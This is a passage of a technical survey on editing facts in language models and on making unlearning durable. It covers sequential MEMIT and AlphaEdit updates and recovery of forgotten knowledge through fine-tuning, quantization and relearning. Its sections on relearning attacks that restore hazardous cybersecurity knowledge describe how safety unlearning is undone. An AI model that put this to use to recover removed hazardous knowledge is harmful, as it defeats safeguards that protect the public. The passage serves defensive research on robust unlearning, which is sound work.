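A developer could repeat the search with other random openings and measure how much the target varies, though some of this variation would be harmless. The averaged key also differs from the keys that real prompts produce. This difference is an error in the forward map rather than in the data, so the standard δ doesn't include it.

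Measuring success directly may be more practical. A developer could try several regularization strengths and keep the one that works best on paraphrases and unrelated prompts not used in the edit. Most-Probable Early Stopping takes a similar approach. Like the discrepancy principle, it stops once the fit is good enough, but it judges the fit by the model's answer rather than by a noise level.

### Why ignoring the noise level can fail

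In the 1980s, Anatoly Bakushinskii proved that no heuristic rule (one that ignores the noise level) can guarantee worst-case convergence for an ill-posed problem, as summarized in *Hanke-Raus heuristic rule for variational regularization in Banach spaces* (2016). Worst-case convergence means that the largest possible error in the solution goes to zero as the noise does.

Suppose a heuristic rule converged for all exact data. Noise-free data are allowed at every noise level, so the rule must return the exact solution for them. Take a sequence of noise-free data sets that approach some other exact data y. The rule returns the exact solution for each, but each is also a noisy version of y, so these solutions must approach the exact solution for y. The exact solution would then depend continuously on the data, which is false for problems that fail Hadamard's third condition. A rule that uses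 δ avoids the contradiction because it can return different solutions for the same data at different noise levels.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise* (2018) reports that heuristic rules are often very successful in practice. Some also provably converge if the noise meets certain conditions. *A numerical comparison of some heuristic stopping rules for nonlinear Landweber iteration* (2022) describes the same worst-case limit for rules for stopping an iteration, and explains that they too can converge under conditions on the noise.

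The theorem does not apply directly to an edit with known keys, because such an edit is a finite linear system, whose shortest least-squares solution always depends continuously on the data. The edit is therefore well-posed in the sense of Nashed, which requires only this kind of stability (Flemming, 2018, *Variational Source Conditions, Quadratic Inverse Problems, Sparsity Promoting Regularization*). According to the lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020), convergent heuristic rules can exist for very ill-conditioned finite systems, but they must depend on the system's dimension.

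This is of little practical use, because convergence does not determine how large the error is at a realistic noise level. Solving a finite system without regularization also converges, but in the example with the singular value 0.00005, it magnifies an error 20,000 times.

Errors in the keys cause the same problem even in a finite system. As with the edit keys (1, 0) and (1, ε), the solution can change discontinuously when two keys become identical, so Bakushinskii's argument applies again, and no rule that ignores the size of the errors in the keys can converge for every specification. If the keys are known to be accurate only to within 0.05, an editor could treat two keys closer than that as the same key. MEMIT-Merge does something similar by giving all the facts about one subject a shared target value.

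## What happens when corrections accumulate

A developer who edits a deployed model will usually have to edit it again, because facts keep changing. Conference slides by Wang and colleagues illustrate two ways a long series of edits can fail. The model can forget, and name the Matterhorn as the tallest mountain, or it can collapse and output "Mount Mount Mount".

In an early study of this damage, Gu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and two Llama models on eight general tasks, including reasoning, summarization and dialogue. As they made up to 20 ROME edits one at a time, scores fluctuated and drifted downward. After one edit, 20% of the entries in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits 73% had. Some of this damage may come from the mismatched keys in ROME's released code, but scores also fell in most cases when they used MEMIT with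 larger batches of edits. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the entries of a weight change that are largest relative to the original weights. Keeping 40% of the entries preserved over 94% of editing performance, though they left open whether RECT would still work over longer runs of edits.

Two papers from 2026 examine whether edits made one after another can produce the same weights as a single large batch, which usually does much less damage.

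### Adding an edit to a solved batch

Suppose a developer has already made t edits. MEMIT's joint solution for them is

Δ_t = B_t A_t⁻¹, where A_t = λC0 + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ and B_t = Σ eᵢkᵢᵀ.

Here eᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ is the residual measured against the original weights W₀. A new edit with key k and residual e adds kkᵀ to A and ekᵀ to B. Since B_t = Δ_tA_t = Δ_t(A_{t+1} − kkᵀ), the new B is

B_{t+1} = Δ_tA_{t+1} + (e − Δ_tk)kᵀ.

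Multiplying by the inverse of A_{t+1} gives

Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + (e − Δ_tk)kᵀA_{t+1}⁻¹.

Liu and colleagues prove this formula. They call the update batch-equivalent because the weights after each edit are exactly those that a single batch of all the edits so far would give. The term −Δ_tk subtracts the change that earlier edits have already made to the output for this key.

An example with a single weight shows why the subtraction matters. Let the original weight be 0, every key be 1 and λC0 be 1, and suppose the developer keeps requesting an output of 1. The first edit raises the weight to 1/2. The second divides the remaining residual of 1/2 by 3 and adds the resulting 1/6, which raises the weight to 2/3. After t edits the weight is t/(t + 1), or about 0.99 after 100. Without the subtraction, each edit would use a residual of 1, and the weight would reach about 4.2 after 100 edits.

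The developer has to store the original weights W₀ and the running sums A and B, but no list of past edits. For LLaMA-3-8B, A takes about 0.8 GB per edited layer, and W₀ and B take about 0.2 GB each, however many edits there are. Existing editors already store C₀, which is as large as A.

The equivalence assumes exact arithmetic. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing the update on Qwen3-8B in 32-bit precision. The table gives the percentage of CounterFact edits for which the model ranked the new answer first.

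| Computation | 2,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| One batch | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| Weights recomputed from W₀, A and B at every edit | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| A inverted afresh, weights updated step by step | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| Inverse and weights both updated step by step | 95.3 | 81.2 |

Updating the inverse step by step avoids inverting a huge matrix for every edit. This version made 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3 in 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT, but it loses ten points to accumulated rounding errors.

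### Remembering only the newest fact

AlphaEdit both confines weight changes with its projector P and protects the keys of earlier edits. To find out whether the projector is what keeps it stable, Wang and colleagues used the test described earlier, which they call memorize-the-latest because the model has to retain only the newest fact and its original knowledge. The update for this task satisfies

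Δ_t(C0P + kkᵀP + I) = (V0 − W_{t−1}K0)K0ᵀP + (v − W_{t−1}k)kᵀP,

where V0 = W₀K0 holds the original outputs for the preserved keys. AlphaEdit leaves out both terms containing K0 by treating K0ᵀP as zero, although it is only close to zero. The difference V0 − W_{t−1}K0 equals −(Δ₁ + … + Δ_{t−1})K0, so the total omission is

−(Δ₁ + … + Δ_t)C0P.

Every past edit contributes to this sum. In the two-input example, the projector allows changes only to the second weight. Raising that weight by 1 shifts the output for the preserved key (0, 0.1) by 0.1, so 100 such edits shift it by 10.

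The table sets LLaMA-3's sentiment scores (SST), given earlier, beside its scores for general knowledge (MMLU), grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and inference between sentences (NLI).

| | SST | MMLU | CoLA | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.831 | 0.562 | 0.761 | 0.666 |
| Full update | 0.846 | 0.548 | 0.779 | 0.668 |
| Update without the K0 terms | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

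The projector alone does not keep the model stable. Dropping the K0 terms removes both the penalty on disturbing preserved keys and the pull back toward their original outputs, and the test doesn't show which removal does more harm. In normal use, AlphaEdit's equation also includes the keys of earlier edits, which restrain later changes.

When each update includes the keys from earlier edits, Wang and colleagues prove by induction that the sequential changes add up to the solution for making all the edits in one batch. The proof works for any choice of the projector P, including the identity matrix, which gives MEMIT. They conclude that an editor is stable because it matches a sensible batch problem, and that the projector is unnecessary.

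Their experiments support the second half of this. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3 in batches of 100. When MEMIT ignored the keys from earlier edits, it had 57% efficacy and 48% locality, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.3 to 54 million. When it protected them, efficacy was 99.9%, locality 80% and perplexity 9.7. AlphaEdit, which also protects earlier edits, did worse than this version of MEMIT, with 98.9% efficacy and 69% locality. The need for protection varies by model. On Qwen2.5, perplexity rose only from 9.2 to 10.0 when MEMIT ignored earlier edits.

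### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues derive worst-case limits on how much t edits can increase the length of W. They assume that no key is longer than c_k, no residual is longer than c_e, and the average of kkᵀ has no eigenvalue below a positive constant α. In the table, μ is the smallest eigenvalue of λC0.

| Kind of editor | Change at each edit | Limit on growth |
|---|---|---|
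| History-agnostic, ignoring earlier edits | ekᵀ(kkᵀ + λC0)⁻¹ | c_e t / (2√μ) |
| History-regularized, with earlier keys in A | ekᵀA⁻¹ | (c_e c_k/α)(1 + log t) |
| Batch-equivalent | (e − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹ | c_e c_k/α |

The logarithm arises because the eigenvalues of A grow in proportion to the number of edits, so the change at edit t is at most c_e c_k/(tα), and the sum of 1/t grows like log t. In the one-weight example, the three updates give weights of 50, 4.2 and 0.99 after 100 edits. Liu and colleagues use a similar example to show that all three rates can occur.

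The assumption about α requires the edit keys to span every direction, but a key in LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 entries, so 10,000 single edits cannot satisfy it. For runs that short, the preserved keys still limit the batch-equivalent change, but the limit, c_e√t/(2√μ), grows with the square root of the number of edits. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that keys and residuals can grow along with the weights when a model is close to collapse, so the limits describe gradual drift better than the final breakdown.

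### Ten thousand single edits

Liu and colleagues then made 10,000 edits, one at a time, to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3-8B. History-agnostic editors typically failed within a few hundred edits. History-regularized editors lasted for thousands, but with MEMIT, the model's weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, as both the edits and the model's sentiment accuracy deteriorated. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT still worked after all 10,000 edits. These are its results on Qwen3-8B, in percent.

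| Dataset | Edits | Success | Generality | Locality | SST | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 83.0 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 84.0 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| ZsRE | 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 82.5 | 70.5 |

The weights kept growing. On CounterFact, the length of the first edited matrix rose from 170 to 212 between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, though the other four edited matrices changed much less.

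Much of the shortfall in the 11.3% locality score probably comes from the scoring method. Liu and colleagues describe locality as the share of unrelated prompts on which the model keeps its original answer. By that definition, GRACE, which stores edits outside the network and leaves the weights alone, should score close to 100%, but it scored 21.6% on LLaMA-3. The test evidently requires the dataset's reference answer to be the model's top choice, and the unedited model often prefers another answer. Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 20.8% on LLaMA-3, close to GRACE's score, so it lost little by this measure.

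Qwen3-8B has no comparable baseline, so it is unknown how much locality the first 1,000 edits removed. The next 9,000 removed more than a fifth of what remained. Generality is also weak on CounterFact, because the new answer was the top choice for only about half of the paraphrases.

Sequential editing can damage a model even when it matches the batch solution, because the batch solution itself does damage. When Wang and colleagues made 10,000 sequential edits with a method designed to match the batch solution, LLaMA-3's average score on six general tasks fell from 0.627 to 0.555. The largest drop was in MMLU, from 0.562 to 0.360. Qwen2.5's average fell only from 0.673 to 0.647.

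### Whether AlphaEdit already matches the batch solution

The two papers appear to contradict each other. AlphaEdit includes earlier keys in its equation, so Liu and colleagues class it as history-regularized and say that it falls short of the batch solution. Wang and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit reproduces the batch solution exactly.

Wang and colleagues define the residual as v − W_{t−1}k, using the weights just before the edit. Liu and colleagues' formula for history-regularized editing instead uses v − W₀k, which does not subtract the effect of earlier edits. Adding the correction −Δk turns the second residual into the first. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit is therefore the same update that Wang and colleagues attribute to AlphaEdit itself, apart from the choice of regularization strength.

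The reason the history-regularized editors broke down in the experiments is less clear. Liu and colleagues do not specify which weights they used to compute the residuals. Their formula suggests the original weights, but they also remark that residuals can grow with the weights, which suggests they used the edited ones.

The result also depends on which model is used to compute the target values. In their main method, Liu and colleagues compute every key and value with the original model, so these stay fixed. Wang and colleagues search for new values with the edited model after each batch. Their proof still holds for whatever keys and values the editor recorded, but a single batch computed from the original model would have used different values. In inverse-problem terms, the editor solves its equations exactly, but the data change from batch to batch.

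This can make a considerable difference. The table compares one batch of 2,000 CounterFact edits with the same edits in 20 batches, in percent.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | MEMIT | 99.8 → 99.9 | 88.3 → 95.3 | 87.5 → 80.0 |
| LLaMA-3 | AlphaEdit | 95.3 → 98.9 | 77.1 → 93.9 | 87.4 → 68.6 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.8 → 99.8 | 94.3 → 96.5 | 79.1 → 74.9 |
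| Qwen2.5 | MEMIT | 99.9 → 99.8 | 94.4 → 92.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | AlphaEdit | 99.9 → 99.8 | 94.0 → 92.2 | 83.4 → 83.1 |

Wang and colleagues call the results nearly identical and attribute the slight differences to the recomputed values. That description fits Qwen2.5, but AlphaEdit's locality on LLaMA-3 differs by almost 19 points. Editing several layers may contribute to the differences, because changing earlier layers makes the keys recorded for later layers outdated.

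Recomputing the values is not necessarily harmful. Liu and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B with MEMIT's scheme for spreading an edit over several layers, where their equivalence proof doesn't apply. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, success was 92.1% for a single batch, 89.7% for sequential edits with fixed values and 93.8% for sequential edits with recomputed values. On ZsRE the figures were 91.3%, 88.8% and 98.3%, in the same order. A missing correction is therefore a more likely explanation for the breakdown than recomputed values. Rerunning the history-regularized editors with only the residual changed would show which explanation is right.

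### Shrinking each change afterwards

RECT and PRUNE both reduce a weight change after an editor has computed it. Liu and colleagues applied them, along with two similar methods, to a version of AlphaEdit without protection for earlier edits. The methods delayed the collapse, but the benefit lasted only a few hundred edits, and stronger shrinking made the edits less successful. The gain was marginal when earlier edits were protected. Shrinking helps so little because the total change grows linearly with the number of edits, so if every change is half as large, the total reaches the same size after twice as many edits.

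Shrinking updates also breaks the equivalence between sequential and batch editing, because each update is calculated as if the editor had applied the previous one in full. Wang and colleagues address this by carrying the discarded part forward into the equation for the next update. When they used RECT to keep only 20% of the entries, efficacy was 60% without this step and 98.5% with it. PRUNE made almost no difference once MEMIT protected earlier edits, because the changes were rarely large enough for PRUNE to reduce.

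### Interference between edits

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, examine how a run of edits affects the output for one edited fact. A single edit has the form Δᵢ = aᵢbᵢᵀ, where aᵢ is a change in the output and bᵢ determines which keys trigger it. The total shift for an edited key k_e is the sum of (bᵢᵀk_e)aᵢ over all edits. They define the superimposed noise on that fact as

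‖Σ Δᵢk_e‖² − ‖Δ_ek_e‖².

The noise is large when k_e triggers many unrelated edits and their output changes point in similar directions. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3, editing success fell as the noise rose, and it fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level. AlphaEdit's edits triggered each other much less than MEMIT's did.

DeltaEdit, the editor by Cao and colleagues, builds on AlphaEdit and also controls the output changes. If earlier edits already shift the output for a new key unusually far, DeltaEdit restricts the search for aᵢ to directions nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. After 3,000 single CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3, the new answer was the model's top choice for 93.9% of edits, compared with 77.1% for AlphaEdit, and locality was 34.2%, compared with 17.6%. On ZsRE the two editors were almost equal. Cao and colleagues suggest that the answers in ZsRE resemble each other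 less, so edits interfere less to begin with.

The definition counts some useful changes as noise. In the one-weight example, the second batch-equivalent edit contributes only 1/6, while the total after 100 edits is 0.99. The second edit's noise is therefore about 0.95, even though the output is almost exactly what the developer requested. The distance between the edited layer's output for k_e and the wanted value v_e would be a better measure.

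### When a later edit contradicts an earlier one

Sometimes the developer wants to replace an earlier edit. Suppose one edit makes the model name Boris Johnson as prime minister, and a later one changes the answer to Liz Truss. If both edits stay in the sums A and B, they conflict just as the John Smith facts did within one batch, so batch equivalence does not prevent the problem.

The developer has to remove the old pair before adding the new one. If the key is the same, A does not change, and B changes by (v_new − v_old)kᵀ. The correct update is therefore

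(v_new − v_old)kᵀA⁻¹.

Wang and colleagues give a general rule for such replacements, but their printed formula has a mistake. It subtracts a term for the value that remains after the conflict is resolved. In a simple replacement, that is the new value, so the added and subtracted terms cancel and the update is zero. Subtracting the old value's term gives the result above.

The experiments cover only the extreme case in which every earlier edit should disappear. With the right terms in the equation, efficacy on LLaMA-3 was 100% for the newest facts and 8.4% for the discarded ones, close to the 7.9% measured before any editing. The experiments did not test repeated changes to the answer to a single question.

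Replacing a fact requires the old key and value, so the running sums are no longer enough, and the developer must keep a record of individual edits. Wang and colleagues detect conflicts by looking for identical keys. Since edits to the UK's monarch and its prime minister share a key, this rule would delete one edit when the other changes. It will also miss a contradiction if the editor averages over different random openings each time, because two edits to the same fact will then have slightly different keys.

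## Whether a correction survives later changes to the weights

After correcting a model, developers often change its weights again, either by fine-tuning it for a new task or by rounding the weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Most tests of a correction measure only the corrected model's outputs, so they can't show whether the model has lost some information or still holds it but no longer outputs it.

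A later change perturbs the finished weights W + Δ after Δ has been fixed, whereas instability in computing an edit means that a small error in the specification causes a large error in Δ. In a linear model, making one problem less severe makes the other worse. Suppose a step of length 1 in some weight direction changes the output by σ. If σ is 10, changing the output by 1 takes a step of 0.1, so the calculation shrinks errors in the specification tenfold, but a later step of 0.1 in the opposite direction undoes the correction. If σ is 0.1, the calculation magnifies errors tenfold, but undoing the correction along that direction takes a step of 10.

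### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a model can recall facts it was supposed to forget after being fine-tuned on them, that is weak evidence that it had kept them, because the training may have taught them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. If the model does well on the held-out facts, it must still have contained them.

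They tried three methods: gradient ascent with a penalty for getting worse on the retain set, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set toward a random vector. They chose settings that reduced accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

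Facts the model learned later were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. Gradient ascent and training on wrong answers brought the recovery rate below 35%, but it stayed high with RMU. Benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

A reader of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's summary of these results, objected that the test might be too strict. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model could leave a gap that matches the missing knowledge so closely that a little training might restore it. Roger replied that a gap so easy to fill would give little protection against misuse. The choice of facts in the test also answers much of the objection, because a model can't work out the year of one event from the years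 of unrelated ones. The objection has more force for a connected body of knowledge or a skill.

A low score after retraining doesn't prove that the facts were removed. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some would not expose the others.

A model can recover what it unlearned without anyone attacking it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another method and found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the original performance. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, while data-protection law may require removal. That distinction is hard to maintain for a model whose weights are public, because its users can fine-tune it.

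### Rounding can bring knowledge back

Quantization stores each weight as one of a few allowed values, such as 16 values with 4 bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models that had been trained to forget some knowledge, with a penalty for losing the knowledge they were meant to keep. At full precision, these models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but after 4-bit quantization they kept 83%. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little.

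The table shows their scores on a set of BBC news articles, at full precision and after 4-bit rounding. The scores measure how closely the model's text matches the reference. NPO is the gentler variant of gradient ascent described earlier.

| Model | Verbatim recall of forget set | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
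| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 27.9 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |

In the two models that were also trained on the retain set, rounding the weights undid the unlearning along with its side effects, and both ended up close to the rounded original. Rounding did not create the recovered knowledge, since it barely affects the retrained model's knowledge of the forget set. Unlearning by gradient ascent without the retain set survived rounding only because it had already destroyed the model.

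Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning changes the weights so little that most of them round to the same values as the original weights. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight lowered from 0.31 to 0.28 still rounds to 0.3. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) puts a typical change at around 0.000001 and the gap between allowed values at about 0.00084. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that over 99.9% of weights round to the same value with or without unlearning.

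This is only part of the explanation. Lowering a weight from 0.26 to 0.24 makes it round to 0.2 instead of 0.3, so a small change sometimes has a large effect. With the figures from *Forgetting That Sticks*, about one weight in 840 would cross a rounding boundary, and each would move about 840 times as far as unlearning had moved it. The average change is therefore about the same after rounding, but concentrated in a few scattered weights. Rounding also shifts weights by about 0.0002 on average, or 200 times the unlearning change, and the forgetting has to survive this larger disturbance.

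*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives an explanation that fits this better: the model often forgets only within a narrow region of weight space, and a small change in any of many directions moves the weights out of that region. On the same news benchmark, the paper found that unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and 54% after 4-bit rounding. The problem thus remained in September 2026, two years after Zhang and colleagues described it.

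### When forgetting is permanent

A complete collapse in a model's scores can also be temporary. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) sent the language model Yi-6B 100 unlearning requests in a row, using gradient ascent at three learning rates. They then briefly fine-tuned it on the forget set. The table gives accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after fine-tuning. The last column shows how far unlearning moved the model's internal activations.

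| Learning rate | Forget set | Retain set | Shift in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 | 133 |

The recovery on the forget set could be new learning, since the model trained on that data again. The retain set was not part of the fine-tuning, so the recovery there means that at the lower rates the model must have kept the knowledge even while its outputs were nearly useless. At the highest rate the forgetting lasted, but the model also lost everything else.

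Xu and colleagues found one case that looked both permanent and targeted, using WAGLE, Jia and colleagues' method for selecting which weights to change. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because the fine-tuning included none of the forget set. In their main experiments, a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, which suggests the change was less targeted than it looked.

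### Strong and weak directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied which changes to a model's activations survive retraining. They computed the principal components of the activations on the forget set, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the few directions with the most variation, and retraining often reversed over 90% of those changes. Changes along directions with little variation lasted much better.

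Their linear approximation gives the share of a change that t steps of retraining reverse as

1 − exp(−cσ²t),

where σ² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance takes 100 times as many steps to recover. This is nearly the same as the fraction of an exact solution that early stopping recovers. In terms of inverse problems, someone who retrains briefly is solving for the old behavior with early stopping, and the weak directions are the ones they don't reach.

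Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU, removes the strongest components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acts on the weaker ones. They combined it with an earlier method, CIR, which removes strong components from the gradients. The base method, MLP Breaking, makes the feed-forward outputs on the forget set perpendicular to their original values. The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, using the same kind of held-out test as Deeb and Roger.

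| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hazardous knowledge after unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| With CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Combining CIR and MCU leaves the model's accuracy not far above the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU alone does little. Removing the same number of middling or random components instead of the strongest ones left accuracy after retraining at about 37%, so it matters which components are removed. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the result survives quantization.

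### Two models with the same outputs

Unlearning may not last even when the model's outputs closely match those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two had almost identical outputs on both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. A network trained from random weights to imitate the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. A similar experiment with arithmetic gave the same result.

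So two networks can agree on the test data while one of them is much closer to the old behavior. If retrain equivalence only requires matching predictions, as defined earlier, the imitator nearly achieves it. The forward map from weights to behavior discards the difference between these networks, so no test of their outputs on that data can reveal it.

This suggests unlearning first, then training a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model. Developers call this imitation step distillation, and many already use it to make smaller models. Lee and colleagues found that the fresh network usually learned the desired behavior without picking up much of the hidden ability. In some cases it learned the forgotten material almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. It did less well when the unlearned model was a poor one.

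Distilling into a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried starting partway. Their method, UNDO, begins distillation from

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to discard. Larger values of α gave more durable forgetting but needed more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

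UNDO also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and the overall trade-off was no better than that of some rival methods. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as was used in pretraining.

### Whether staying close to the original weights is to blame

A penalty on weight changes limits side effects, but it may also leave the old behavior easy to restore. Zhang and colleagues attribute quantization failures to this conflict. They note that unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while ordinary training of large models uses rates of 0.0001 or more.

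SURE tests this idea by using a larger learning rate but changing only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. On the Harry Potter novels, adding SURE to gradient ascent with retain-set training cut knowledge of the books after 4-bit rounding from 33.7 to 4.8, but it also cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. With NPO, SURE reduced verbatim recall after rounding from 66.0 to zero and left truthfulness intact, though knowledge of the retain set at full precision fell from 57.0 to 46.1. A larger change to the weights can therefore survive rounding, but the damage to the model's other abilities varies widely.

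UNDO comes closest to a controlled test of distance, because α sets how far the new network starts from the old one. On the Korean task, durability rose roughly in proportion to α.

Other results show that removing the retain penalty isn't enough to make unlearning last. Deeb and Roger weakened RMU's retain penalty until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered the forgotten facts. It often did so even with no retain penalty. NPO without a retain penalty removed all measured knowledge of the news articles, but rounding the weights restored much of it. However, these penalties constrain the model's activations or outputs rather than its weights, and a model's outputs can be terrible even when its weights have barely moved. The experiments are therefore evidence against the retain penalty as the cause, but not against small weight changes.

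Moving the weights as far as possible is also a poor goal. At the highest learning rate, Xu and colleagues moved the model far enough to make forgetting permanent, but this ruined the model. Combining CIR and MCU made forgetting last longer without that damage by choosing where to change the weights. Methods that limit every weight change equally therefore do conflict with making a correction last, but a method that limits some directions more than others may avoid part of that conflict.

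### Using editing methods to unlearn

Knowledge editors might suit unlearning because they can overwrite a fact with something harmless. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They made Llama-2-7B forget 10% of the questions by replacing each answer with either the word "dummy", a wrong answer, or an evasive one. They compared ROME with IKE, which puts examples of the edit in the prompt, and WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory.

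The benchmark compares the unlearned model's preferences between right and wrong answers with those of a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. A model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference. Two of the nine combinations passed, and none of the four standard unlearning methods did.

Both successes have drawbacks. ROME passed with "dummy" as the answer, but the edited model scored 0.15 for general usefulness, compared with 0.61 for the retrained model. With the other two kinds of answer, ROME damaged the model so badly that it gave no output for many questions. IKE passed using wrong answers and scored 0.47 for usefulness, but it doesn't change the weights, so removing the examples from the prompt restores the original model.

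Hossain and Kagal looked only at outputs and did not fine-tune or round the edited models. They cite Patil and colleagues (2023), who found that facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT could still be recovered from the model's hidden states and by rephrasing questions. So far there is little reason to think that editors remove knowledge more permanently than other methods.

### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

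Unlike unlearning, which fails when old knowledge returns, an edit can fail simply because the model loses the new fact. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several language models and then fine-tuned them on questions unrelated to the edits, covering 254 configurations. The edits generally decayed. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2, fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, reduced efficacy on ZsRE from 93% to 50%. With 100 edits, the same fine-tuning reduced efficacy by 35 points for AlphaEdit and 10 for MEMIT.

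Fine-tuning sometimes erased an edit without restoring the original answer. One edit changed the model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the answer was London. The edits that disappeared had changed the model's activations less than the ones that survived.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because it stores edits in the null space of existing knowledge, where fine-tuning can overwrite them without affecting the loss. But the gradient for a single layer's weights W is a sum of terms gkᵀ, where k is a key from the fine-tuning data and g is the gradient for the layer's output. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves W unchanged along any direction that those keys don't use, which suggests that edits in unused directions would be preserved. Yang and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit's projection excludes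 very few directions in Llama-3-8B, so its edits may not be confined to unused directions anyway.

Wen (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that fine-tuning erases edited facts much more readily than facts from pretraining. This matches Deeb and Roger's result with the invented birthdays, which were also added late and were easier to remove. Wen also found that freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning preserves significantly more of the edits.

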